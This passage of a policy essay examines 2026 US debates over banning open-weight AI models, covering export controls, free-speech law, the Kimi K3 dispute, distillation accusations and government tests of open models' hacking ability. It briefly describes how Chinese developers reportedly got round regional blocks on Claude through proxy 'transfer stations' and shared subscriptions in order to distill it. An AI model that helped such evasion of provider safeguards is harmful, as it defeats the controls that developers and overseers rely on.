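MacCarthy proposes a much narrower ban than Hawley's. He calls it a terrible idea to ban models simply because they are open. He wants the government to test all highly capable models, open and closed, American and foreign, and to ban those that fail. He concedes that American law cannot easily reach facilities and users abroad. To address this, he proposes cooperating with China, and he thinks the United States would have more leverage if every model had to pass its tests to enter the American market.

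Copyright is the best of his comparisons, because it also concerns files that cost nothing to copy. Decades of enforcement have not eliminated pirated films, but businesses mostly pay for what they use. The comparison with child pornography is weaker, because almost every government condemns it and helps remove it, while many governments would see no reason to delete a useful language model that Washington had banned.

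Peng and MacCarthy can both be right. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the government bans a model that 100,100 Americans and American companies use.

| Users | Before the ban | Share who stop | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10,000 | 95% | 500 |
| Hobbyists and researchers | 90,000 | 50% | 45,000 |
| Criminals | 100 | 20% | 80 |

Total use falls by more than half, as MacCarthy would expect, but for each criminal who stops using the models, 475 companies and 2,250 other users stop too. The ban is clearly worthwhile if one of the 20 criminals would have started an epidemic, but not if they would only have written slightly better scam emails.

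The people who give up would probably be the least skilled. This helps MacCarthy more than it may seem to, because the usual worry about biological weapons is that a model could help people who lack the skill to make one on their own, and those people may also be bad at finding banned files. But downloading a file from a foreign website is far easier than growing a virus, so anyone who could do the laboratory work with a model's help could very likely download the model. A ban would do more to stop people who act on impulse or never get far with their plans, and they are less dangerous to begin with.

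A ban is also easier to defend if it covers only models that have failed a serious safety test. The 9,500 companies would still lose useful models, but the government could tell them what danger they were helping to avoid. Under Hawley's bill, they would also lose harmless models, and the government could not point to a danger that justified the loss.

### The powers the government already has

The United States may not need a new law to restrict a model. In 2026, officials suggested using several existing powers against Chinese models, but each is poorly suited to published weights for a different reason.

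Export controls are the most developed means of enforcement. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that they have long covered software, source code and electronic transmissions of non-public technical data. The "non-public" condition leaves a large gap for anything already on the internet.

The Biden administration kept that gap open when it first tried to control weights directly. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, released on 13 January 2025, would have required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials would normally have refused licences for exports outside a short list of allied countries. The rule also applied to weights trained abroad on chips subject to US controls. But it exempted published weights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls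 On AI*, and closed models trained with less computation than the most powerful published one. If someone had published a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, closed models below that level would have escaped the control too. The exemption for closed models was sensible because a rival who can download a stronger model has little use for a weaker stolen one.

The rule never took practical effect. The Commerce Department believed that no existing model met the rule's criteria, and on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* reports. The text stayed in the regulations, however, and the National Law Review warned that officials could revive it without notice. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says a new rule removed the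 text, including the control on weights, on 19 November 2026.

Meanwhile, the Commerce Department had found a quicker method, a letter to Anthropic in June 2026 that relied on a power over emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence users. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel to treat a model as a controlled item and access to it as an export. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, agrees that the authority is unsettled. Still, the letter worked at once because Anthropic was an American company that could turn off access to its model. The government could presumably send a similar letter to an American developer before it released an open model. Export controls make much less sense for a Chinese model that Americans download, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don't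 Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls it puzzling to impose export controls on imports. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

The Entity List has the same limitation. Americans could go on downloading a listed developer's models, though cautious companies might prefer not to.

The president's emergency economic powers fit better because they cover dealings with foreign companies in both directions. After declaring an emergency, the president could forbid commercial transactions involving Chinese models. In 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based on these powers to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States. Cutting off the supplier was enough because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, but model weights keep working without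 any further transactions with the developer.

The emergency law also has an exception for "information or informational materials", whatever their format. Federal judges relied on it in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok. It is unclear whether model weights count as informational materials, but a company that wanted to keep using a Chinese model would argue that they do.

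Just Security suggests that an American developer who thinks a Chinese model contains stolen intellectual property should go to the International Trade Commission, which investigates unfair imports. The commission can issue an exclusion order to keep infringing goods out, or order a company to stop dealing in goods already in the country. The developer would have to prove the theft, a higher standard than an official's accusation. But *ClearCorrect* concerned this same commission, and if the ruling still holds, customs officers could seize weights on a hard drive but the commission could not block a download of them. Congress would have to change the statute to make this route useful.

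### Are weights speech?

Any law against publishing or downloading weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it, and it counted posting the code online as exporting it.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and sued when the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him. It held that source code was speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing scheme gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline and lacked proper court review. The full court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its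 rules before the judges could decide. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protected source code, but did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

The government won a similar case in 1996. It had let the engineer Philip Karn export a book with encryption code printed in it but refused to let him export the same code on a disk. The judge assumed that the code was speech but still upheld the refusal, because the government was concerned with what the disk could do, not with the ideas on it.

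It is harder to argue that weights are speech than that source code is. People write source code and can read it, whereas weights come from training, and nobody learns much by reading billions of numbers. The judges in Bernstein's case expressly left open whether their reasoning covered compiled code, which only machines read, and weights seem closer to compiled code than to source code. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and it would be odd if a scientific result lost its protection because understanding it takes a computer. Even if a court treated weights as speech, it could follow the reasoning in Karn's case and allow a restriction aimed at what the model can do.

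DeepSeek has no First Amendment rights in China, but its American users may have a right to receive what it publishes. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda mailed to them from abroad. But in January 2025 it upheld the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, mainly because the app collected Americans' data. The government could use the TikTok ruling against DeepSeek's own app, but the ruling would help little against weights running on an American company's machines, which don't have to send anything to China.

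Vagle argues that any licensing regime for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights count as speech. The standard protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the censor to quickly either grant a licence or go to court. The censor had to prove its case there, any ban before the ruling had to be brief, and the court had to rule promptly.

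These rules would suit model weights fairly well. An agency might have 30 days to test a model against published criteria, and would then have to allow the release or justify blocking it to a judge, who could hear evidence about weapons in private. This would prevent officials from blocking a release by never answering, a delay that a small developer could hardly survive. However, the government might lose a case in which the danger was real but the evidence was thin, and it could not recall the model afterwards. The unpublished letter that restricted Anthropic's models would be a poor template.

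### What a ban could achieve

A ban could keep a model out of the federal government without relying on a legal theory about imports or speech, because agencies may choose their own software and can hold contractors working on their systems to the same restrictions. A purchasing rule would address much of the worry that a Chinese model might leak official data or write sabotaged code, without restricting anyone else.

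A ban could also keep a model out of most American companies, since they fear penalties and get their models from hosts that the government can regulate. This would help if the danger came from ordinary business use, for example if companies were building a model with a hidden flaw into hospitals and power stations. Enforcement wouldn't have to be perfect, because the damage would depend on how many companies used the model.

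The same measures would do almost nothing against foreign states, which can get the model file anywhere and run it on their own machines. Criminals abroad are just as hard to reach, and an import rule would hardly deter an American criminal who is prepared to attack a hospital. The time to stop a model that poses these dangers is before its release, and the US government can do that only with developers it can reach.

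A ban on a model that is already public therefore stops mainly law-abiding businesses from using it. They would need a replacement, and unless an American open model was good enough, many would have to buy one from companies that sell closed models.

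## The 2026 dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 American officials discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models that many American businesses had begun to use. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, had released Kimi K3 on 16 July (Fortune, 2026). The model came close to the best American models at a fraction of their price (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). By August anyone could download its weights.

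Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. K3 is therefore open-weight but not open-source in the strict sense, and a large American host cannot lawfully sell access to it without such an agreement.

### Plans that officials had already dropped

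The administration had considered restrictions before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four plans from 2025, on the word of unnamed people close to the administration:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber director's office considered an advisory about threats from these developers, which would have discouraged American companies from using their models.
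- The White House considered an order allowing US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

The hosting order might have worked like a ban in practice, since no cloud company can guarantee that a model is secure. Officials who worried that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four plans. By July 2026 some of them had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and the officials most concerned about China had more influence.

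The government also held back for diplomatic reasons. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration had waited to avoid friction with Beijing.

K3 revived the discussion. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report citing more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials. The president's chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries spent weeks debating how far to intervene. Their options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models.

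The cloud option would have been especially effective against K3 because the model's licence required Amazon to sign an agreement with Moonshot before offering it to customers. Amazon could not have signed if it were barred from doing business with Moonshot, so the government could have removed K3 from the largest American hosts without a law about model weights. A company running K3 only for its own staff would apparently have needed no agreement.

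### Two letters

Technology companies responded with two open letters in the same week, and some reports treat them as one.

| | Start-up letter | Industry letter |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 July | 24 July |
| Behind it | The Little Tech Association, a new trade group | NVIDIA, Microsoft and other large companies |
| Signatories | Almost 200 | 25 at first, more than 270 by 3 August |
| Addressed to | President Trump, the commerce secretary and other officials | Policymakers in general |
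| Request | Do not cut off Chinese open-weight models | Avoid premature restrictions on open models |

The figures for the first letter come from HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. Newcomer puts the number at over 200 and calls the group the Little Tech Alliance. The start-up incubator Y Combinator backed both letters, which may explain some of the confusion. NVIDIA also launched a separate group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which The Next Web says started with 37 members. The Decoder puts the alliance's membership at more than 230. That is close to the number of signatories on the industry letter, which Willison (2026) put at 235 on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*.

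The start-ups openly asked to keep access to Chinese models and warned that losing them could cripple the next generation of American start-ups. But the industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, never mentions China, as Just Security points out. It defends open weights in general, although the strongest open-weight models in July 2026 were Chinese.

OpenAI and Google were not among the first 25 signatories of the industry letter, but both had signed by 27 July. Amazon also joined later. Anthropic did not sign.

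### The industry's case

The NVIDIA letter argues that an open model creates competition well beyond the companies that train models. Cloud companies can compete to host the same weights, chip makers can compete to run them, and small firms can build products on them. A business can also reserve its most expensive model for the tasks that need it. Suppose a hypothetical company spends $100,000 a month on a closed model, and an open one could do 80% of the work at a fifth of the price. Moving that work would cut its monthly bill to $36,000, with $20,000 going to the closed model and $16,000 to the open one. A ban would remove that saving and give the closed developer less reason to lower its price.

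They also argue that open weights give customers more control. For example, a company that changes supplier can keep whatever it has added to the model. If it had fine-tuned a closed model through the developer's service, it would probably have to start again.

The security argument is more doubtful. The signatories say that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June fits the second point, since every customer lost the model at once, which could not happen to a company with its own copy of K3. But if researchers found a serious flaw in K3, nobody could make every user install a corrected version, whereas Anthropic can correct Fable 5 for all its customers.

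The signatories agree that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", that a developer loses control of weights after release, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition and want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm is sensible for fraud, but the protections, like the evidence NTIA wanted, could come too late for a weapon that kills many people on its first use. The signatories object to "premature" restrictions, which implies that some restriction might eventually be justified, but they do not say when.

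### What the signatories gain

*The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, an essay by the investment firm Foundation Capital, explains the coalition by what its members sell. A few developers sell the model itself, while for most other companies a model is a cost or something that makes their own product more valuable.

| Examples of signatories | What they sell | How open models help them |
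|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, AMD, Intel | Chips | More companies need hardware to run models |
| Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave | Computing power | Customers rent machines to run models |
| Replit, Perplexity, Notion | Software that uses models | They can pay less for models |
| Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Open models, among other things | They can keep publishing |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Nothing directly; they invest in start-ups | Their start-ups need less money |

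These companies would have had commercial reasons to sign even if open weights were dangerous. Their interests are broader than those of a single closed developer, and many of their customers would also benefit from cheaper models. But a chip maker does not pay for the damage a criminal does with an open model, so its interests are a poor guide to how much risk the public should accept.

This explanation doesn't fit OpenAI well, because it earns its money mainly from closed models. Foundation Capital suspects that OpenAI gave up little by signing, since it could endorse the letter in public and pursue the opposite in private. The letter isn't binding, so the signature is weak evidence of what OpenAI told officials, and it is no evidence that OpenAI told them the opposite.

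### What Amodei asked for

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed that they help competition and give customers more control. His objections came from two fears, and he did not think a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would address either.

Amodei's greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger does not depend on whether models are open. He points out that the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

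He also fears that someone will misuse a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, or that the model itself will behave dangerously. He thinks open models may be riskier because developers cannot monitor or withdraw them. But legitimate American businesses are rarely the ones likely to misuse them.

He asked for these measures instead:

1. **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling and other ways around the rules.
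2. **Action against large-scale distillation.** The government should deter Chinese companies from copying the abilities of American models in this way.
3. **Mandatory testing.** Developers should have to submit every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

The first two mainly address the fear about authoritarian governments, and the third addresses misuse. Amodei spoke well of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He thinks testing should settle whether open models are more dangerous, and he mentions research, partly Anthropic's own, that might make them safer. He also says testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons.

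The statement does not specify what should happen when a model fails the tests. If the developer could publish it anyway, the tests would be little more than a disclosure requirement. Amodei presumably wants a dangerous model to stay private until its developer fixes the problem, and a government would need the power to block its release. Axios noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had long supported safety regimes that in some cases included licensing. The law firm Mishcon de Reya accurately read the statement as a request for restrictions narrower than a ban, but it is unclear how narrow they would be.

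### Would this ban the best open models?

Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that Amodei rejects a ban and then asks for measures that would make good open models very hard to produce. Masnick accepts that chip controls are not aimed at a business model. He objects mainly to the crackdown on distillation. He thinks it adds nothing to safety, because testing would catch a dangerous ability however the model acquired it, and that it only holds back cheaper competitors. He also expects mandatory testing to become paperwork that only the largest companies can manage.

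Masnick's argument about distillation overlooks Amodei's first fear. American tests cannot catch a model that a Chinese company trains in secret for the army. If distillation improves that model, stopping distillation could help even if the company never publishes the weights. Masnick can reasonably object on other grounds, by doubting that Chinese military power depends much on distilled chatbots.

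His argument about the effects is stronger. The best open models in July 2026 came from China, so anything that slows Chinese developers also slows the best open models, whatever its purpose. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that measures against distillation affect updates to existing models fairly soon, while limits on computing power affect the large training runs behind new flagship models. Amodei's first two requests would therefore slow Chinese developers at both stages. They would not restrict American open developers or stop Americans from using K3.

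The effect of testing depends on how strict it is and what counts as passing. Suppose an open and a closed model can both help someone make a biological weapon. The closed developer could pass by showing that its monitoring reliably stops such requests. The open developer would have to show that its safeguards survive fine-tuning, or that the ability is missing. At that level of ability, the same rule might stop every open release but few closed ones.

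Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open one. He says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and complains that Anthropic's statement does not address this. If open models reached the forbidden level in July 2027 and tests stopped them there, they would remain legal, but the best ones would go from six months behind closed models on that date to 18 months behind in July 2028 and 30 months behind in July 2029.

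Amodei could accept all this and still have a good answer, which is that a developer should not publish a model that could help somebody start an epidemic if nobody knows how to publish it safely. The rule would affect the best open models first because they would gain that ability before other open models. Claude would have to meet the same standard. If somebody found safeguards that survive fine-tuning, open developers could catch up again.

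I find this answer convincing for biological weapons, where a single failure could be catastrophic, but less so for hacking, where the same ability also helps defenders and the damage is usually smaller. Amodei's proposal would need a separate threshold for each danger. Otherwise, officials could use a test of whether a model can help start an epidemic to justify withholding one that is only good at finding software flaws.

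The proposal also has a practical weakness that Masnick does not emphasize. If China refused to take part, the tests would bind American open developers such as Meta and Reflection, while Moonshot could keep publishing its models. American businesses would then depend even more on Chinese models, unless the government also banned their use, which Amodei rejects.

### The accusation of capture

On the Sunday after K3's release, David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused the leading closed developers in a post on X of wanting "the government to eliminate their open-source competition." He called them a duopoly in revenue, which suggests he meant OpenAI and Anthropic. Sacks had been the administration's chief AI adviser, so he may well have known about private discussions, but his post gave no evidence of them.

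Other evidence comes from anonymous sources. One source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI companies "or their allies" brought officials an idea for banning open models every three to five months. "Allies" could mean a paid lobbyist or a sympathetic think tank, and the company might have had little to do with either. The New York Times had more sources. It found, according to The Decoder's summary, that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security.

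OpenAI answered that open and closed models both have a role. Its spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. His denial does not cover his colleagues or milder restrictions. Anthropic declined to comment to the Times, but Amodei had already denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models. The Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, as The Decoder notes.

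The denials and the newspaper's account may both be true, because a company can oppose a ban on open models and still ask for sanctions on the Chinese companies that make the best ones. Amodei publicly asked for action against those companies. That action might make his customers' cheapest alternatives worse, even if he asked for it only because he feared the Chinese government.

The companies on the other side also lobbied in private. According to The Decoder, executives at NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that OpenAI and Anthropic would persuade the White House and secure their own market position, so they planned a response by message, phone and video call. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

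Padilla may be right about the companies, but some people who worry about AI also worry about their own employers. On 28 July, according to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. That request concerns closed developers at least as much as open ones, which suggests that protecting sales was not the signatories' only aim.

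The theory that sincere campaigners give companies cover also fits this dispute less well than the one in 2023. Alexander reports that most AI safety organisations stayed quietly neutral. A few others proposed policies incompatible with open weights, but they treated the harm to open models as a regrettable side effect. He says he does not follow every organisation.

Alexander is neutral too, although he doubts that open weights can last. He thinks governments are bad at preparing for disasters but react strongly after them, so campaigning for a ban in advance would use up influence and probably fail. If criminals cause serious damage with open models, he thinks the government will act anyway. This argument assumes that a small disaster will come before a large one. He acknowledges the best objection, that bioterrorism is rare and AI is improving quickly, so there might be no attack in the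 short period when models help only a little.

In July 2026, much of the pressure for restrictions came from officials worried about China and, if the reports are right, from companies that sell closed models. Fear of catastrophic misuse was part of the argument, but the organisations most concerned about it mostly stayed out of the dispute.

### Did Moonshot copy Claude Fable 5?

Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3. He distinguished ordinary distillation, which he called vital to open innovation, from covert copying on an industrial scale. Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table" for companies whose conduct amounted to theft.

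Moonshot told China's National Business Daily in July that K3's improvements came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. This claim could be true even if the company had trained K3 on some of Claude's answers.

Masnick (2026) reports in Techdirt another doubt, raised by several people he does not name. They could not see how Moonshot had managed it in time, since Fable 5 was new and Anthropic had switched the model off for part of the period. The shutdown began on 12 June, 34 days before K3's release.

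Moonshot could hardly have begun the main training run after Fable 5 appeared and finished a model as large as K3 by mid-July, so training on Fable 5's answers cannot explain the whole model. Moonshot could have used those answers in later fine-tuning, which can be quick, and it could have used older versions of Claude for much longer.

In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) reported that six Chinese developers had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies used proxy services called "transfer stations" to get around regional blocks, and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. The agencies named several older Claude models that Moonshot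 had used, and stated that the company had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3.

The agencies may have intelligence that they cannot publish, so their statement deserves some weight. But parts of the advisory are careless. The agencies say that DeepSeek took data from GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and DeepSeek had published R1 that January. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but their dates would still be wrong. The doubt about Fable 5 also concerns dates. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open model that Moonshot could have used without a secret campaign because OpenAI gives it away.

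Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. OpenAI similarly accused people associated with Moonshot. Both companies can see their own traffic, so they are well placed to know, but their claims are hard for anyone else to check. I think Moonshot probably trained on Claude's answers, but this alone probably doesn't explain K3's quality. Nobody outside these companies can say how much worse K3 would have been without those answers.

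Masnick thinks it is hypocritical to call this theft. American developers trained their models on other people's work, and Anthropic paid a large settlement over pirated books. He has a point, though it doesn't settle whether Moonshot broke the law or its agreements. Anthropic can also protect itself without restrictions on K3's users. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes changes that make it harder to extract Claude's reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation. According to The Business Times, increasingly effective defences of this kind had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model.

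### What the government did

The White House did not impose a blanket ban. After the outcry from Silicon Valley, it turned instead to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder. It then took other measures against some of the dangers.

| 2026 | Measure | Effect on an American company running its own copy of K3 |
|---|---|---|
| August | Voluntary government review of closed frontier models before release | None |
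| September | Advisory about distillation | None |
| October | Order to federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese companies' AI | Probably none, unless it supplies those agencies |
| November | Licences for large-scale remote use of advanced chips by Chinese companies | It keeps K3, but later models may be delayed |
| November | Entity List entries for an Alibaba subsidiary and other firms | None |
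| November, under discussion | Public disclosure of Chinese models in use | A notice on its website |

The review framework exempts open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework's unpublished text includes a statement that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. Chan told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, thought the exemption could help Chinese developers. The exemption would be a strange result if OpenAI and Anthropic had captured the government, since officials would review their models but not open ones.

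The September advisory was also milder than the one officials had considered in 2025. Its three immediate recommendations are that American AI companies look for suspicious use, alter their answers to suspected copiers and share information with each other. None of these requires a business that uses K3 to change anything.

In October China's commerce ministry protested against an American order telling federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry's description does not make clear whether the order covers weights that an agency runs on its own computers. The ministry also objected to American sanctions over trade secrets. But in November Reuters reported that officials had stopped short of punishing Chinese AI companies. That is hard to reconcile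 with the ministry's protest unless the sanctions concerned other firms.

That report, carried in Hindustan Times as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, cites three unnamed people who said that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed making companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use. The plan would apply to Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. It was unclear whether the plan would go ahead. The aim was to discourage companies from using Chinese models without forbidding it, so a disclosure rule could have some of the effect of a ban if customers took the label as a warning. A customer who learned that Airbnb uses Qwen would not know whether it mattered, and Just Security argues that such labels would be meaningless without published tests.

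Two days later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a report whose first group of recommendations was to build an American alternative.

Just Security's proposal lies between the government's approach and a ban. The government would test Chinese models, publish the results and set standards, and only then decide which models and uses to restrict. This would be fairer than banning K3 because of an unpublished accusation. But the proposed standards cover political bias as well as security, and the essay predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. If officials wrote the standards to produce that result, the tests would lead to the same ban, only more slowly.

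The chip rule may have the largest effect. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued it on 15 November, and it took effect four days later (BIS, 2026). Some operators of data centres in other countries must get permission by 17 February 2027 to keep serving Chinese companies. Moonshot rents most of its computing power for training and prefers overseas providers. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that the gap between major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if Moonshot lost that access completely, and that its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. On 23 November the department added an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore and several other firms to the Entity List, which makes it harder for them to buy chips, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. Alibaba denied that the subsidiary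 had diverted any chips.

This was close to what Amodei had asked for on chips, but that doesn't show that Anthropic caused it, since the United States had been restricting China's access to chips for years. The rule addresses the fear of Chinese military power better than a ban would, because it also affects models that Chinese companies never publish. It does nothing about misuse of K3. If Chinese developers slow down and nobody replaces them, the rule will also leave American businesses with older open models while closed ones improve.

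China could restrict the supply of open models more directly. Its draft export controls cover models that meet certain technical thresholds. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that these include 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters and a top-ten place worldwide on relevant leaderboards. K3 exceeds the parameter threshold. China's commerce ministry said the controls would not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, American businesses might still be able to pay for access to the best Chinese models, but they could no longer download them.

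## GLM-5.3 and the evidence on cyberattacks

The companies that defended open weights in July 2026 wanted governments to respond to demonstrated harms, and hacking soon became the danger with the most evidence. Over the next four months, government institutes and companies tested how well open models could attack computer systems. During that time, somebody stole personal data from seven South Korean financial firms, apparently with help from Chinese open models.

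### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, was the British institute's first public estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking ability. AISI tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for older closed models that did about as well. It measured the lag as the time between the release of the closed model and that of the open one.

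One test consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking its encryption. The 18 easiest suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the eight hardest normally require a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times.

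| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model with similar results on the short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, four months older | Claude Opus 4.5, five months older |
| Closed model with similar results on the 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5, almost seven months older | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven months older |
| Price of one full-length run at the 32-step attack | $46 | $1.19 |

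AISI concluded from GLM-5.2's results that open models were 4 to 7 months behind. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The same run cost about $85 with either version of Opus, so an attacker could make 71 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The difference could matter a lot to a criminal who tries thousands of companies and needs only a few to have poor security, though it matters little to a spy agency with a single target. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and running a model privately may cost more or less.

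AISI trusted its results from the simulated network less than those from the short tasks because it had run fewer tests of that kind. The network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, perhaps because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not keep a long plan going. The testers did not optimize their setup for the open models, so they probably underestimated those models slightly.

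Open models can also be only a short time behind closed ones and still be much less capable if closed models have just improved sharply, as they did in April with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, which CAISI says was better than GLM-5.2, but the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. K3 was therefore the best open model at this kind of hacking, but far behind the best closed ones, when officials in Washington were debating whether to restrict it.

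### What Z.ai released

The next open model, GLM-5.3, closed much of that gap. When Z.ai announced it on 14 August, the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then published the weights.

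The model page, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai had expected, and that every improvement over GLM-5.2 came from later training on the same base model. Z.ai reports that this training more than doubled the ExploitBench score, from 24.4% to 54.4%. A law that uses training compute as a threshold would probably treat the two models alike, even though GLM-5.3 is much more dangerous, because they share the stage of training that used the most compute.

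Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 did about as well as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8% on a test called CyberGym) but much worse at turning them into attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that nobody had independently verified these results. Several organisations soon ran their own tests.

### Four sets of tests

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, and Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) on 29 September. The security company Irregular reported its results in October. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a public body, released another evaluation on 30 October. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes that evaluation in detail.

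| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three attempts at each task | About 9.8 points out of 16 | About four months behind leading American models overall |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, 410 attempts | Complete attack in 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Japan's institute | ExploitBench, one attempt at each task | 8.34 points out of 16 | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.22; GLM-5.2: 3.37 |
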